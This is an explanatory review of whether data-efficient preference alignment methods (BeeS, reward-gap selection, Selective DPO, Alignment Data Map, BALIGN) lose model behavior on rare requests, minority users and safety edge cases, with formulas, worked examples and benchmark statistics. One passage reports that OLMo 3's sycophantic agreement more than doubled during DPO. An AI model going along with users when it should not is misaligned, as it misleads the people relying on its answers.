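# Do data-efficient alignment methods lose behavior in rare and tail situations?

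## Data-efficient alignment and the three kinds of tail

Data-efficient alignment trains a language model to behave as people want using only a small, chosen part of the available data. The data are mainly demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good response, and preference pairs, which contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Researchers often report that a model trained on a fraction of a dataset scores as well as a model trained on all of it, or better. In these matched-score claims, the score is usually an average over many test prompts.

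A model's average performance can hold steady while its performance on unusual prompts falls. These prompts belong to the tail, the set of situations that are rare in what people ask or in the training data. The tail includes rare requests, users from minority groups, and safety edge cases. Few researchers have directly tested how data-efficient alignment affects any of these, so much of the evidence comes from related settings such as classifiers.

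### From a pretrained model to an assistant

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text taken largely from the web, but this does not make it an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties. A model with further training gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

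*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for that further training, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts with their responses, still predicting the next token. Contractors then ranked the model's own responses to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for how good a response is. In the last step, which needed no new human labels, the main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the main model toward higher-scoring answers.

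A reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The formula uses one $r$ for all raters, so if two groups want different things, it treats their disagreement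 as noise around a common score.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning in the classic recipe maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of that problem, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the rescaling term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize on the language model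 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over it. Each pair has a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The shift $s(y)$ is therefore positive when training has made $y$ more likely than it was under the reference, and negative when it has made $y$ less likely. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the winner's probability, relative to the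 reference, by more than it raises the loser's.

The loss is an average over pairs, so a kind of request that makes up one pair in a hundred supplies a hundredth of its terms. Training partly corrects for this. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has a strong effect on the model while the model still ranks its two responses in the wrong order, and that the effect fades once the order is right. So after the model has learned the common pairs, the rare ones it still gets wrong carry more of the weight. This correction doesn't help with pairs that were removed before training.

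Preference training is now one of several training stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 pipelines, which run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Most leading companies do not disclose their preference pairs, so public knowledge about training with less data comes mainly from open datasets and fairly small open models.

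### Four ways to save data

One way to use less data is to keep a subset of preference pairs that already have labels. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on a tenth of UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, and these models scored higher on a chat benchmark than models trained on the full dataset. Methods of this kind score each pair and keep those with the best scores. Because the pairs are labeled before selection, these methods save training compute rather than labeling work, and selection uses up some of the saving. Deng and colleagues first train a small model on a random sample, then run both that model and an outside reward model over every pair to measure how far each model rates the preferred response above the other.

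Developers can also choose which answers to label, which suits projects with a fixed number of human labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answer each prompt, a reward model predicts the quality of each answer along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and an algorithm picks two answers to send for comparison. The new labels then improve the reward model for the next batch of prompts. The original UltraFeedback procedure annotates four answers per prompt, and a search for the best and worst answers has to annotate all 30. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* pipeline did as well as older methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to produce the data, because it generates 30 answers per prompt and only two are annotated. The experiments used a large language model as the judge, so the saving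 in human labels is an extrapolation.

Replacing human raters entirely with a model is cheaper still. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at one dollar to more than ten, and of an AI label at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses a written principle to choose between two responses. OLMo 3 used no judge for 125,000 of its preference pairs, and instead took an answer from a large Qwen3 model as the winner and an answer from a very small one as the loser. AI labels save human labor but not training compute, and because they cost so little, the dataset often grows.

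They also bring a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. More data averages out noise but not bias, which repeats in every batch. OLMo 3 provides an example, though it concerns general behavior rather than a tail. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user when it should not) more than doubled in the DPO stage. Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone produced more of it than training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

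Finally, a team can write or handpick a small set of excellent demonstrations and train only on those. This saves both labels and compute, but every example takes careful work. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no preference data. Human judges found its responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues explained the result by proposing that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, so alignment only has to teach it a style. Lambert considers this hypothesis wrong for today's models. He argues that a few thousand examples can change how a model chats but don't give it the harder skills that later training now develops.

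The four approaches can fail on rare cases at different stages. Filtering by a selection score can discard a rare pair that someone has already paid to label, while active selection may never send the pair to a rater. With AI labels, the pair stays in the dataset but the AI judge may label it incorrectly. A handwritten set leaves out any case its writers didn't think of.

### Rare requests, minority users and safety edge cases

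Role-playing requests, such as asking a model to act as a suspicious border officer for interview practice, are rare in preference data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the pairs of several open preference datasets by task. Role playing made up about 1.5% of three of the four general datasets, while information seeking made up 38% to 51%. They then built a mixture called UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and gives better average scores. Role playing makes up 1.1% of UltraMix. Requests that fit none of the eleven named categories drop from 1.5% of TuluDPO to 0.1% of UltraMix, or from roughly 4,000 pairs to 200. Planning, another small category, went up slightly, so the filtering did not shrink everything rare. Whether the lost pairs mattered is unknown, because the 14 benchmarks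 behind the averages test knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, math and code.

A minority user may ask an ordinary question. For example, a Muslim homeowner who avoids paying interest may ask how to finance a house. Most raters would prefer a clear comparison of fixed and variable mortgage rates, which wouldn't help this person. Ouyang and colleagues employed 40 contractors and acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not any broader notion of human values. Users also differ in language. Djuhera and colleagues found that most of their datasets were 96% to 99% English. The exception was TuluDPO, with about 12% in other languages.

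A safety edge case is a request close to the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. For example, nearly everyone who asks which household cleaners one must never mix wants to avoid making a toxic gas, but a very few want to make one. A model can fail by helping with harm or by over-refusing, which means turning away a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples in Zhou and colleagues' dataset dealt with toxic or malicious prompts. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. These numbers are small, and there is no otherwise identical model trained on a full dataset for comparison.

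The three kinds of tail overlap, but a situation can belong to one without belonging to the others. The border-officer request may come from a user who is typical in every other way, and the mortgage question is among the most common in personal finance. The question about cleaners uses everyday words and may be common in real use, but the training data contain few examples of where to draw the line. It helps to distinguish situations that are rare among users from those that are rare in the data, because one that is common in use but rare in the data can cause frequent harm.

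Developers have an understandable reason to overlook this. Djuhera and colleagues labeled every pair for language and safety but left both labels out of their selection recipe, because neither correlated significantly with performance after training. That choice is sensible for raising a benchmark average, but a recipe tuned this way includes nothing to protect a group or a type of hazard that the benchmarks do not measure.

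### Losing the tail and never having had it

If we train two copies of the same starting model, one on the full data and the other on a reduced set, and their average scores are equal, is the copy trained on less data worse on the tail?

The significance of equal average scores depends on what they measure. Many matched-score claims rest on a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a case in which the win rate was misleading even on ordinary prompts. It compares two models on grade-school math problems, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 general LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 such problems. With GPT-4o as the judge, the general model had the higher win rate even though it got a significant number of answers wrong.

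The full data may not have covered the tail either. If a dataset of 200,000 pairs contains nothing on interest-free home loans, discarding 90% of it removes nothing on that subject. Models trained on the full data and on the subset may both serve the homeowner badly, but the reduction in data isn't the cause. To tell whether it is, researchers need to compare tail performance in the starting model, the model trained on all the data, and the model trained on the subset. If full training improved the tail and reduced training improved it less, the reduction lost some of the gain. If full training left tail performance unchanged, there was no gain to lose, although a badly chosen subset could still push the score below the starting model's. A better selection rule can keep rare examples if the full data contains them. Otherwise, new examples are needed.

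*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an excellent response to a prompt never appears among the responses compared in the data, a DPO training step leaves its probability unchanged. The loss can therefore fall arbitrarily far without making that response more likely.

However, the theorem describes an idealized case. In a real network, the same parameters produce every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. One harmful effect is that DPO often lowers the probability of the winner along with that of the loser, and Lambert cites work suggesting that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. The effects can also be useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its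 fine-tuning data.

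## How preference pairs are selected, and what the matched scores show

When a developer filters preference pairs by a selection score, whether a rare pair is kept depends on what the score measures. Four recent rules use different scores, and two of those scores rank pairs in opposite order. The researchers who proposed each rule make a matched-score claim for it.

### Four scores for a preference pair

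Deng and colleagues' rule, BeeS, keeps the pairs with the largest margins, where the margin is the winner's score minus the loser's. They assume that each label reflects the true difference in reward plus a random error. These errors reverse some labels, so a reward model fitted to the labels learns weaker preferences than the true ones. If the errors completely outweigh the reward, the best-fitting model has no preference. Pairs with large margins are less likely to have reversed labels, so training on them strengthens the learned preferences again.

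BeeS takes an external margin from the outside reward model and an implicit margin from the small model trained on a random sample. The implicit margin equals $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, the difference in shifts from the DPO loss. On UltraFeedback the two margins hardly correlate, so a pair can have a clear winner by one measure and a reversed label by the other. BeeS converts each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then combines them with Bayes' rule:

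$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

The clip function replaces any margin below $L$ with $L$ and any margin above $U$ with $U$. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 and derive $U$ from the data. Because the probabilities multiply, a single very low margin pushes a pair down the ranking. The formula also assumes that the two sources make independent errors. If neither scoring model was trained on many requests of some kind, both may well make the same mistake on them, and combining their scores protects less against error than the formula implies.

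Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, take the other side and keep the pairs with the least clear winners. Their score is the implicit margin multiplied by DPO's $\beta$:

$$\Delta r = \beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]$$

Here the shifts come from a preference-trained model and its earlier version. The reasoning builds on Rafailov and colleagues' description of how a pair's effect on the model fades as the gap $\Delta r$ grows. The effect is scaled by $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, which is one half when the gap is zero and approaches zero as the gap grows.

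The rule keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. A gap is negative when the scoring model favors the response labeled as the loser. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of their derivation, but their ranking puts them first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair.

Selective DPO, from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drops difficult pairs. It splits the dataset at random into two halves, trains a DPO model on each, and uses each model to score the half it has not seen. Three such splits produce six models and three scores for every pair. The score is the DPO loss on the unseen pair:

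$$\text{VL} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and train on them from easy to difficult. They argue that some pairs are too difficult for a model of a given size to learn. In 40 training runs with four models, the order in which the models learned 300 test pairs varied little. The best share of data to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance, so mislabeling did not seem to be the main problem.

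The Alignment Data Map scores responses and ignores the preference label. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, adapted the idea from dataset cartography, which maps the training examples of classifiers. For the $n$ responses to a prompt, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they compute a mean for quality and a variance for variability:

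$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \mu)^2$$

In the main experiments, a response's score is its similarity in meaning to an answer from GPT-4o. The rule removes the third of the prompts whose responses vary most in score, then keeps the half of the rest with the highest mean scores. This leaves a third of the data, in which all the responses are good and choosing between them is hard.

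Since this score needs no labels, a developer could apply it before paying any raters, although Lee and colleagues used labels that already existed. Because the rule drops prompts with a low mean, it drops the kinds of prompts that most models answer badly, and rare requests are likely to include such prompts. Lee and colleagues did not examine this effect.

### Five invented pairs

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. Each rule keeps two of the five pairs. All the rules use the same implicit margin, which equals the reward gap because $\beta$ is 1. For BeeS, $L$ is −2 and $U$ is 6.

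| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS probability | Loss on unseen pair | Response scores (winner, loser) | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News summary with a clear winner | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.40 | BeeS, Selective DPO |
| 2. Coding question with two good answers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.88, 0.84 | BeeS, Data Map |
| 3. Border-officer role play | −1.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.66, 0.62 | Selective DPO, Data Map |
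| 4. Interest-free home loan, correctly labeled | −1 | −1 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 0.45, 0.65 | Reward gap |
| 5. Arithmetic, wrong answer labeled as the winner | −4 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.30, 0.90 | Reward gap |

For pair 1, BeeS converts the external margin of 5 to (5 + 2)/8 = 0.875 and the implicit margin of 3 to 0.625, then combines them into a score of 0.92. BeeS rejects the role play in pair 3 because the external reward model scores the losing response higher, even though the implicit margin is positive. The Data Map first removes pairs 1 and 5, whose response scores vary the most, then drops the home loan pair, which has the lowest mean score of the remaining three.

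The label on the home-loan pair is right for a homeowner who avoids interest, but both scoring models were trained on typical raters' judgments and score the ordinary mortgage advice higher. The pair's scores therefore resemble those of the mislabeled arithmetic pair, though they are less extreme. Three of the rules discard both pairs, and the reward-gap rule keeps both. None of the scores distinguishes a correct label that reflects an unusual need from a wrong label.

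If a single model scores the pairs, the two rules rank them in exactly opposite orders, whatever the numbers in the example, because the loss in Selective DPO, $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$, falls as the reward gap rises. The tenth that one rule keeps therefore lies entirely within the half that the other discards. The actual methods use different scoring models, so their rankings are not exact opposites, but both teams argue that difficulty rankings change little from model to model.

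### Opposite subsets with similar averages

All four teams used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then tested it on a version of AlpacaEval. For each of the benchmark's 805 prompts, a language model judges the trained model's response against one from a fixed reference model. The table gives the win rates in percent. The first three rows use a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, and the last uses the raw win rate. Because the starting models and judges differ, the win rates are comparable only within a row.

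| Rule | Share of pairs kept | Full data | Selected subset | Random subset of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | 10% | 17.3 | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| Reward gap | 10% | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| Selective DPO | 50% | 18.2 | 24.9 | not given |
| Alignment Data Map | 33% | 18.2 | 17.7 | 13.5 |

The other results are mostly favorable too. With BeeS, Deng and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 18.0% to 26.0% and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 39.7% to 46.2%, but Qwen-2.5-14B gained only 0.2 points. They did not repeat their runs to estimate random variation. On three further datasets, SHP, Skywork and RLHFlow, Qi and colleagues' subset beat the full data in seven of eight comparisons, counting both raw and length-controlled win rates. Several of these differences are tiny. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 18%, sampling error alone is roughly 1.4 points if each prompt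 counts as a win or a loss.

Selective DPO has the largest gains. On Mistral-7B, Gao and colleagues report a rise from 15.1% with plain DPO to 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 10.4% to 17.0% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests conversations of more than one turn, barely changed. Gao and colleagues took the plain DPO results from an earlier paper. They chose the 50% cutoff after looking at runs scored on the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge, which probably favors their method somewhat. For general use, they suggest tuning the cutoff on AlpacaEval 2, so the average score on that benchmark would directly determine how many difficult pairs the model trains on.

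The Data Map does best with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With SimPO, the selected third of the data reached 25.2% on AlpacaEval, against 17.5% for the full data. With DPO, the subset scored lower than the full data. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and in the results that match their DPO runs, the subset averaged 16.8% and the full data 18.0%. On Evol-Instruct, a test with more complex instructions, the subset averaged 40.9% and the full data 44.2%. These DPO results are fairly described as comparable, but not as superior.

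Some rules keep hard pairs and others keep easy ones, and both kinds can match the full data. Hard pairs don't necessarily have a high loss, since the Data Map selects pairs of good answers that are close in quality. The reward gap and Selective DPO are the most clearly opposed rules. Qi and colleagues compared the two and found their own rule, the reward gap, better. But they cut Selective DPO to 10% of the data and describe it as a method based on margins and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Gao and colleagues define it.

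Another result is harder to reconcile with the reward-gap rule. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, which the rule would select first. The model won only 37% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval, against 83% for one trained on 2,000 random pairs. Deng and colleagues scored pairs with a small, lightly trained model and Qi and colleagues with a stronger one, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

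If training on nearly opposite subsets leads to about the same average, the average is a poor guide to which pairs a subset lacks. A plausible explanation is that AlpacaEval mostly rewards a general manner of answering, which a model can learn from many different subsets. Qi and colleagues' experiments support this, because a model trained on a random tenth of UltraFeedback scored within one point of one trained on the full data.

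### What the category results show

These experiments are directly relevant because they train language models on preference data, but most of the results are overall scores. Lee and colleagues don't break down their results by type of request, and their UltraFeedback experiments used only the 19,579 items tagged "Helpfulness" out of about 64,000. Deng and colleagues report separate results for summarization, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and UltraFeedback, but not for categories within them. For the dialogue data, their judge chose which response was "more helpful or harmless", so the single win rate can't show whether a model became more helpful but less safe.

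Qi and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown. They trained reward models on each subset and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its four parts are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each cell below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the full data, first for the reward-gap subset and then for a random tenth of the data.

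| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | −1.3 / −3.2 | +3.0 / −8.8 | +1.5 / −2.1 | −0.9 / −0.3 |
| Skywork | +2.0 / +0.6 | +9.0 / −4.6 | +4.3 / −2.3 | −22.1 / −20.1 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.5 / −1.0 | +4.0 / −0.5 | +2.2 / −0.3 | −1.5 / −1.7 |
| RLHFlow | +7.7 / −1.4 | −0.3 / −1.9 | +1.4 / −1.7 | −7.4 / −1.7 |

Safety scores rose on all four datasets with the reward-gap rule and fell on all four with random selection. This is good evidence that selection need not harm safety and may help it. Reasoning scores fell on all four datasets with the reward-gap rule. On Skywork, the score dropped from 83.5% to 61.4%, but it dropped almost as much with a random tenth of the data, so most of that loss came from having less data. On RLHFlow, the score fell 7.4 points with the reward-gap subset and only 1.7 with the random tenth, so most of that loss came from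 the choice of pairs.

Little of this shows in the overall scores. On Skywork, overall accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, and a chat model trained with DPO on the same tenth of the data beat the full-data model on AlpacaEval 2. The reward model's reasoning loss may not have carried over to the chat model, which is a different model, and the AlpacaEval average can't show whether it did. Including the overall scores, the subset beats the full data in 11 of 20 RewardBench comparisons (55%), although Qi and colleagues put the share at "over 67.5%".

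The gain in Safety also depends on how much data remains. With 10% of SHP, Safety accuracy was 80.6%, slightly above the 79.1% for the full dataset. With 5%, it was 61.8%. This drop was far larger than the gain from selection, though in this case the overall score also fell sharply.

Gao and colleagues tested their chat models on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Selective DPO scored below plain DPO with all four base models. The score fell from 30.4% to 14.5% for Mistral-7B, from 54.8% to 48.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 82.8% to 80.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 44.4% to 43.7% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen's average over the six benchmarks still rose from 73.5% to 74.0%, so the average alone does not show the drop in math.

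Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's large drop. Their rule removes difficult examples, and math problems are often difficult. The model also tended to answer conversationally instead of in the format GSM8K requires, so some correct answers counted as wrong. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. Math isn't rare in preference data, but a rule that removes pairs based on their loss could also hurt performance in a small category that no benchmark covers.

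Gao and colleagues give some indication of what those categories might be. They looked at three pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty in a smaller dataset, where Mistral's performance begins to decline. The pairs involved adding two very large numbers, answering a logical inference question, and translating Japanese into Filipino, and all three were correctly labeled. The easiest pairs they examined contained no complex calculations and no languages other than English. Three pairs are too few to show how common such cases are, but they suggest that a cutoff based on difficulty can affect speakers of less common languages.

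### Selection that limits the loss of general ability

Preference training can also damage abilities a model already has, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule named BALIGN to reduce it. The paper defines forgetting as the drop in average score on five general benchmarks after preference training. The benchmarks cover knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and math.

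BALIGN gives each pair a risk score with three parts:

$$\text{risk} = \tilde{s}_{\text{margin}} + \tilde{s}_{\text{length}} + \lambda\,\tilde{s}_{\text{similarity}}$$

The tildes mean that each part is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last part. The margin part is high when the starting model gives one response a much higher average probability per token than the other. If the model already favors the winner, training adds little new information but still moves the parameters. If it strongly favors the loser, reversing that preference takes a large change. The length part penalizes pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, because that difference can dominate the training signal. The similarity part is high when a pair's vocabulary resembles that of the general benchmarks, on the theory that such pairs interfere with existing skills.

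To check the margin part, Kim and colleagues divided a preference dataset into five equal groups by margin risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each. General ability fell by 0.1 points with the lowest-risk group and by 3.5 points with the highest-risk group. The model trained on the highest-risk group also learned less about the preferences.

They then compared selection rules at 5% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The Llama model lost 5.4 points of general ability after harmlessness training on the full data, and the same amount after training on the 5% chosen by Selective DPO. It lost 3.0 points with BeeS, 1.1 with a random 5%, and 0.9 with BALIGN. Since the random subset avoided most of the loss, the smaller dataset did not cause the losses under Selective DPO and BeeS. Both rules favor pairs with clear winners. The starting model may have already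 ranked many of these pairs correctly, and the margin part penalizes such pairs. Selective DPO normally keeps half of the data, so 5% was an unusually severe setting for it.

BALIGN provided this protection without weakening alignment, which Kim and colleagues measured as the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. On harmlessness, this share rose by 10.8 points with BALIGN, compared with 8.7 for the full data and 7.0 for the random subset. The test is still coarse for rare cases, because it averages over all harmlessness pairs and measures the probabilities of given responses, not what the model writes. BALIGN's similarity component may lead it to keep more pairs with unusual vocabulary, which could incidentally protect behavior on some rare requests, but Kim and colleagues did not test for that.

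### The case for discarding pairs

BALIGN's results show that training on less data can improve both of the things a developer measures. The argument for selection is that much preference data is wrong or unhelpful, so removing it may improve a model on both common and rare requests. Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels of five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with the label in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of code, where mistakes are easier to see. They repeated part of the check with a second reward model and reached similar conclusions.

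Wrong labels could even do more harm in the tail than elsewhere, in which case removing them would help rare requests the most. Suppose each label independently has a 25% chance of being wrong. The correct labels will almost certainly be in the majority among 1,000 pairs of a common type, but with only four pairs of a rare type, there is a 26% chance that at least two labels are wrong and the correct ones have no majority.

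Some experiments fit this argument. In summarization, Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 83% with 2,000 pairs chosen by BeeS and 37% with the full set of about 93,000. Safety also improved on all four of Qi and colleagues' datasets, so the gains can extend beyond ordinary chat.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on a filter that can recognize a wrong label on a rare request. A reward model that disagrees with a label may be wrong, especially about requests unlike its training data. Deng and colleagues saw a hint of this on the dialogue dataset, where pairs with the largest external margins did slightly worse than random pairs (82% against 84%). They attribute the result to preferences unfamiliar to the reward model, although with 400 test prompts the difference could be chance. Removing noise also doesn't explain all of the benefit. When Gao and colleagues used a reward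 model to correct suspicious labels and kept all the pairs, Mistral's win rate rose only from 15.1% to 15.4%, far less than with Selective DPO.

Redundancy is a separate reason to discard data, and in principle a safer one, because a rare pair has few near copies and a filter that removed only near copies would keep it. But BeeS, the reward gap, Selective DPO and the Data Map all score each item independently. Two copies of a common question get the same score, so both are kept or both are removed, and the only example of a rare request doesn't score higher for being unique. Qi and colleagues also included a method that compares examples and picks those least like the ones already chosen. On Skywork, it had the best Reasoning score of any 10% subset, at 64.2%, but this was still 19 points below the score for the full data.

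## How an average hides a loss in the tail, and how the tail is measured

### A large loss in a small group

A benchmark average is a weighted sum of the scores on the groups of prompts inside it. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the prompts and the model succeeds on a fraction $a_g$ of that group, the average and any change in it are

$$\bar a = \sum_g w_g\,a_g, \qquad \Delta\bar a = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta a_g$$

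Suppose that training on less data cuts success from 80% to 40% in a tail that makes up 2% of the prompts. The model now fails on that tail three times as often, but the average drops by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. If success on the other 98% of prompts rises by one point, that adds 0.98 points, for a net gain of 0.18 points in the average.

The 0.8-point drop would be hard to notice even without the gain elsewhere. According to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the makers of AlpacaEval chose its 805 prompts to represent what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. Another 805 prompts from the same users would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate this variation. If each prompt counts as a success or a failure, the standard error of the average on $n$ prompts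 is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)/n}$$

With 805 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, more than twice the drop. This estimate is a little high for AlpacaEval because its judge gives each prompt a probability instead of a win or a loss, and fractional scores vary less.

Comparing two models involves two such errors. If the models' scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. But two models tend to succeed on many of the same prompts, so Miller recommends subtracting their scores prompt by prompt. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls back to 1.8 points.

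Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts an experiment needs. For two models with unrelated scores it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(v_A+v_B)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two models' scores on a single prompt, which equal $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$. The two $z$ values set the risk of error. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), the squared term is 7.85.

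| Difference to detect | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| Average win rate of 50% or 49.2% | 61,000 |
| Tail success rate of 80% or 40% | 20 |
| Tail success rate of 80% or 70% | 290 |
| Failure rate of 1% or 2% | 2,300 |
| Failure rate of 0.1% or 0.2% | 23,500 |

The top two rows describe the same loss. A researcher can detect it with 20 prompts from the tail, but would need 61,000 general prompts to detect it in the average. If 2% of an 805-prompt benchmark belongs to the tail, the benchmark contains about 16 tail prompts, and scoring them separately would give roughly a 70% chance of detecting the loss. Smaller losses need a purpose-built test, because a general benchmark with the same 2% share would need 14,500 prompts to include the 290 tail prompts in the third row.

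The weights in the sum come from the benchmark and can differ from the shares in real use. If a group of users never tried the Alpaca demo, its weight in AlpacaEval is close to zero, so even a large loss on its requests would barely change the score.

A real average can also hide a loss in something larger than a 2% tail. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a set of reward models, trained a small classifier on the internal representations of each, and tested how well it judged six qualities of a response, such as harmlessness and correctness. The classifier for the reward model RM-Gemma-2B averaged 74.4%, against 69.2% for the baseline model Gemma-2-2B, but on harmlessness it scored only 54.5%, against 68.7% for the baseline. Harmlessness counted for a sixth of the average, and gains on the other five qualities outweighed the 14-point loss. The classifier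 for another reward model, UltraRM-13B, also scored 54.5% on harmlessness, so both classifiers may have given the more common answer every time. Huo and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so their result shows how an average can hide a loss but is not evidence about the effects of data selection.

### When a test finds no failures

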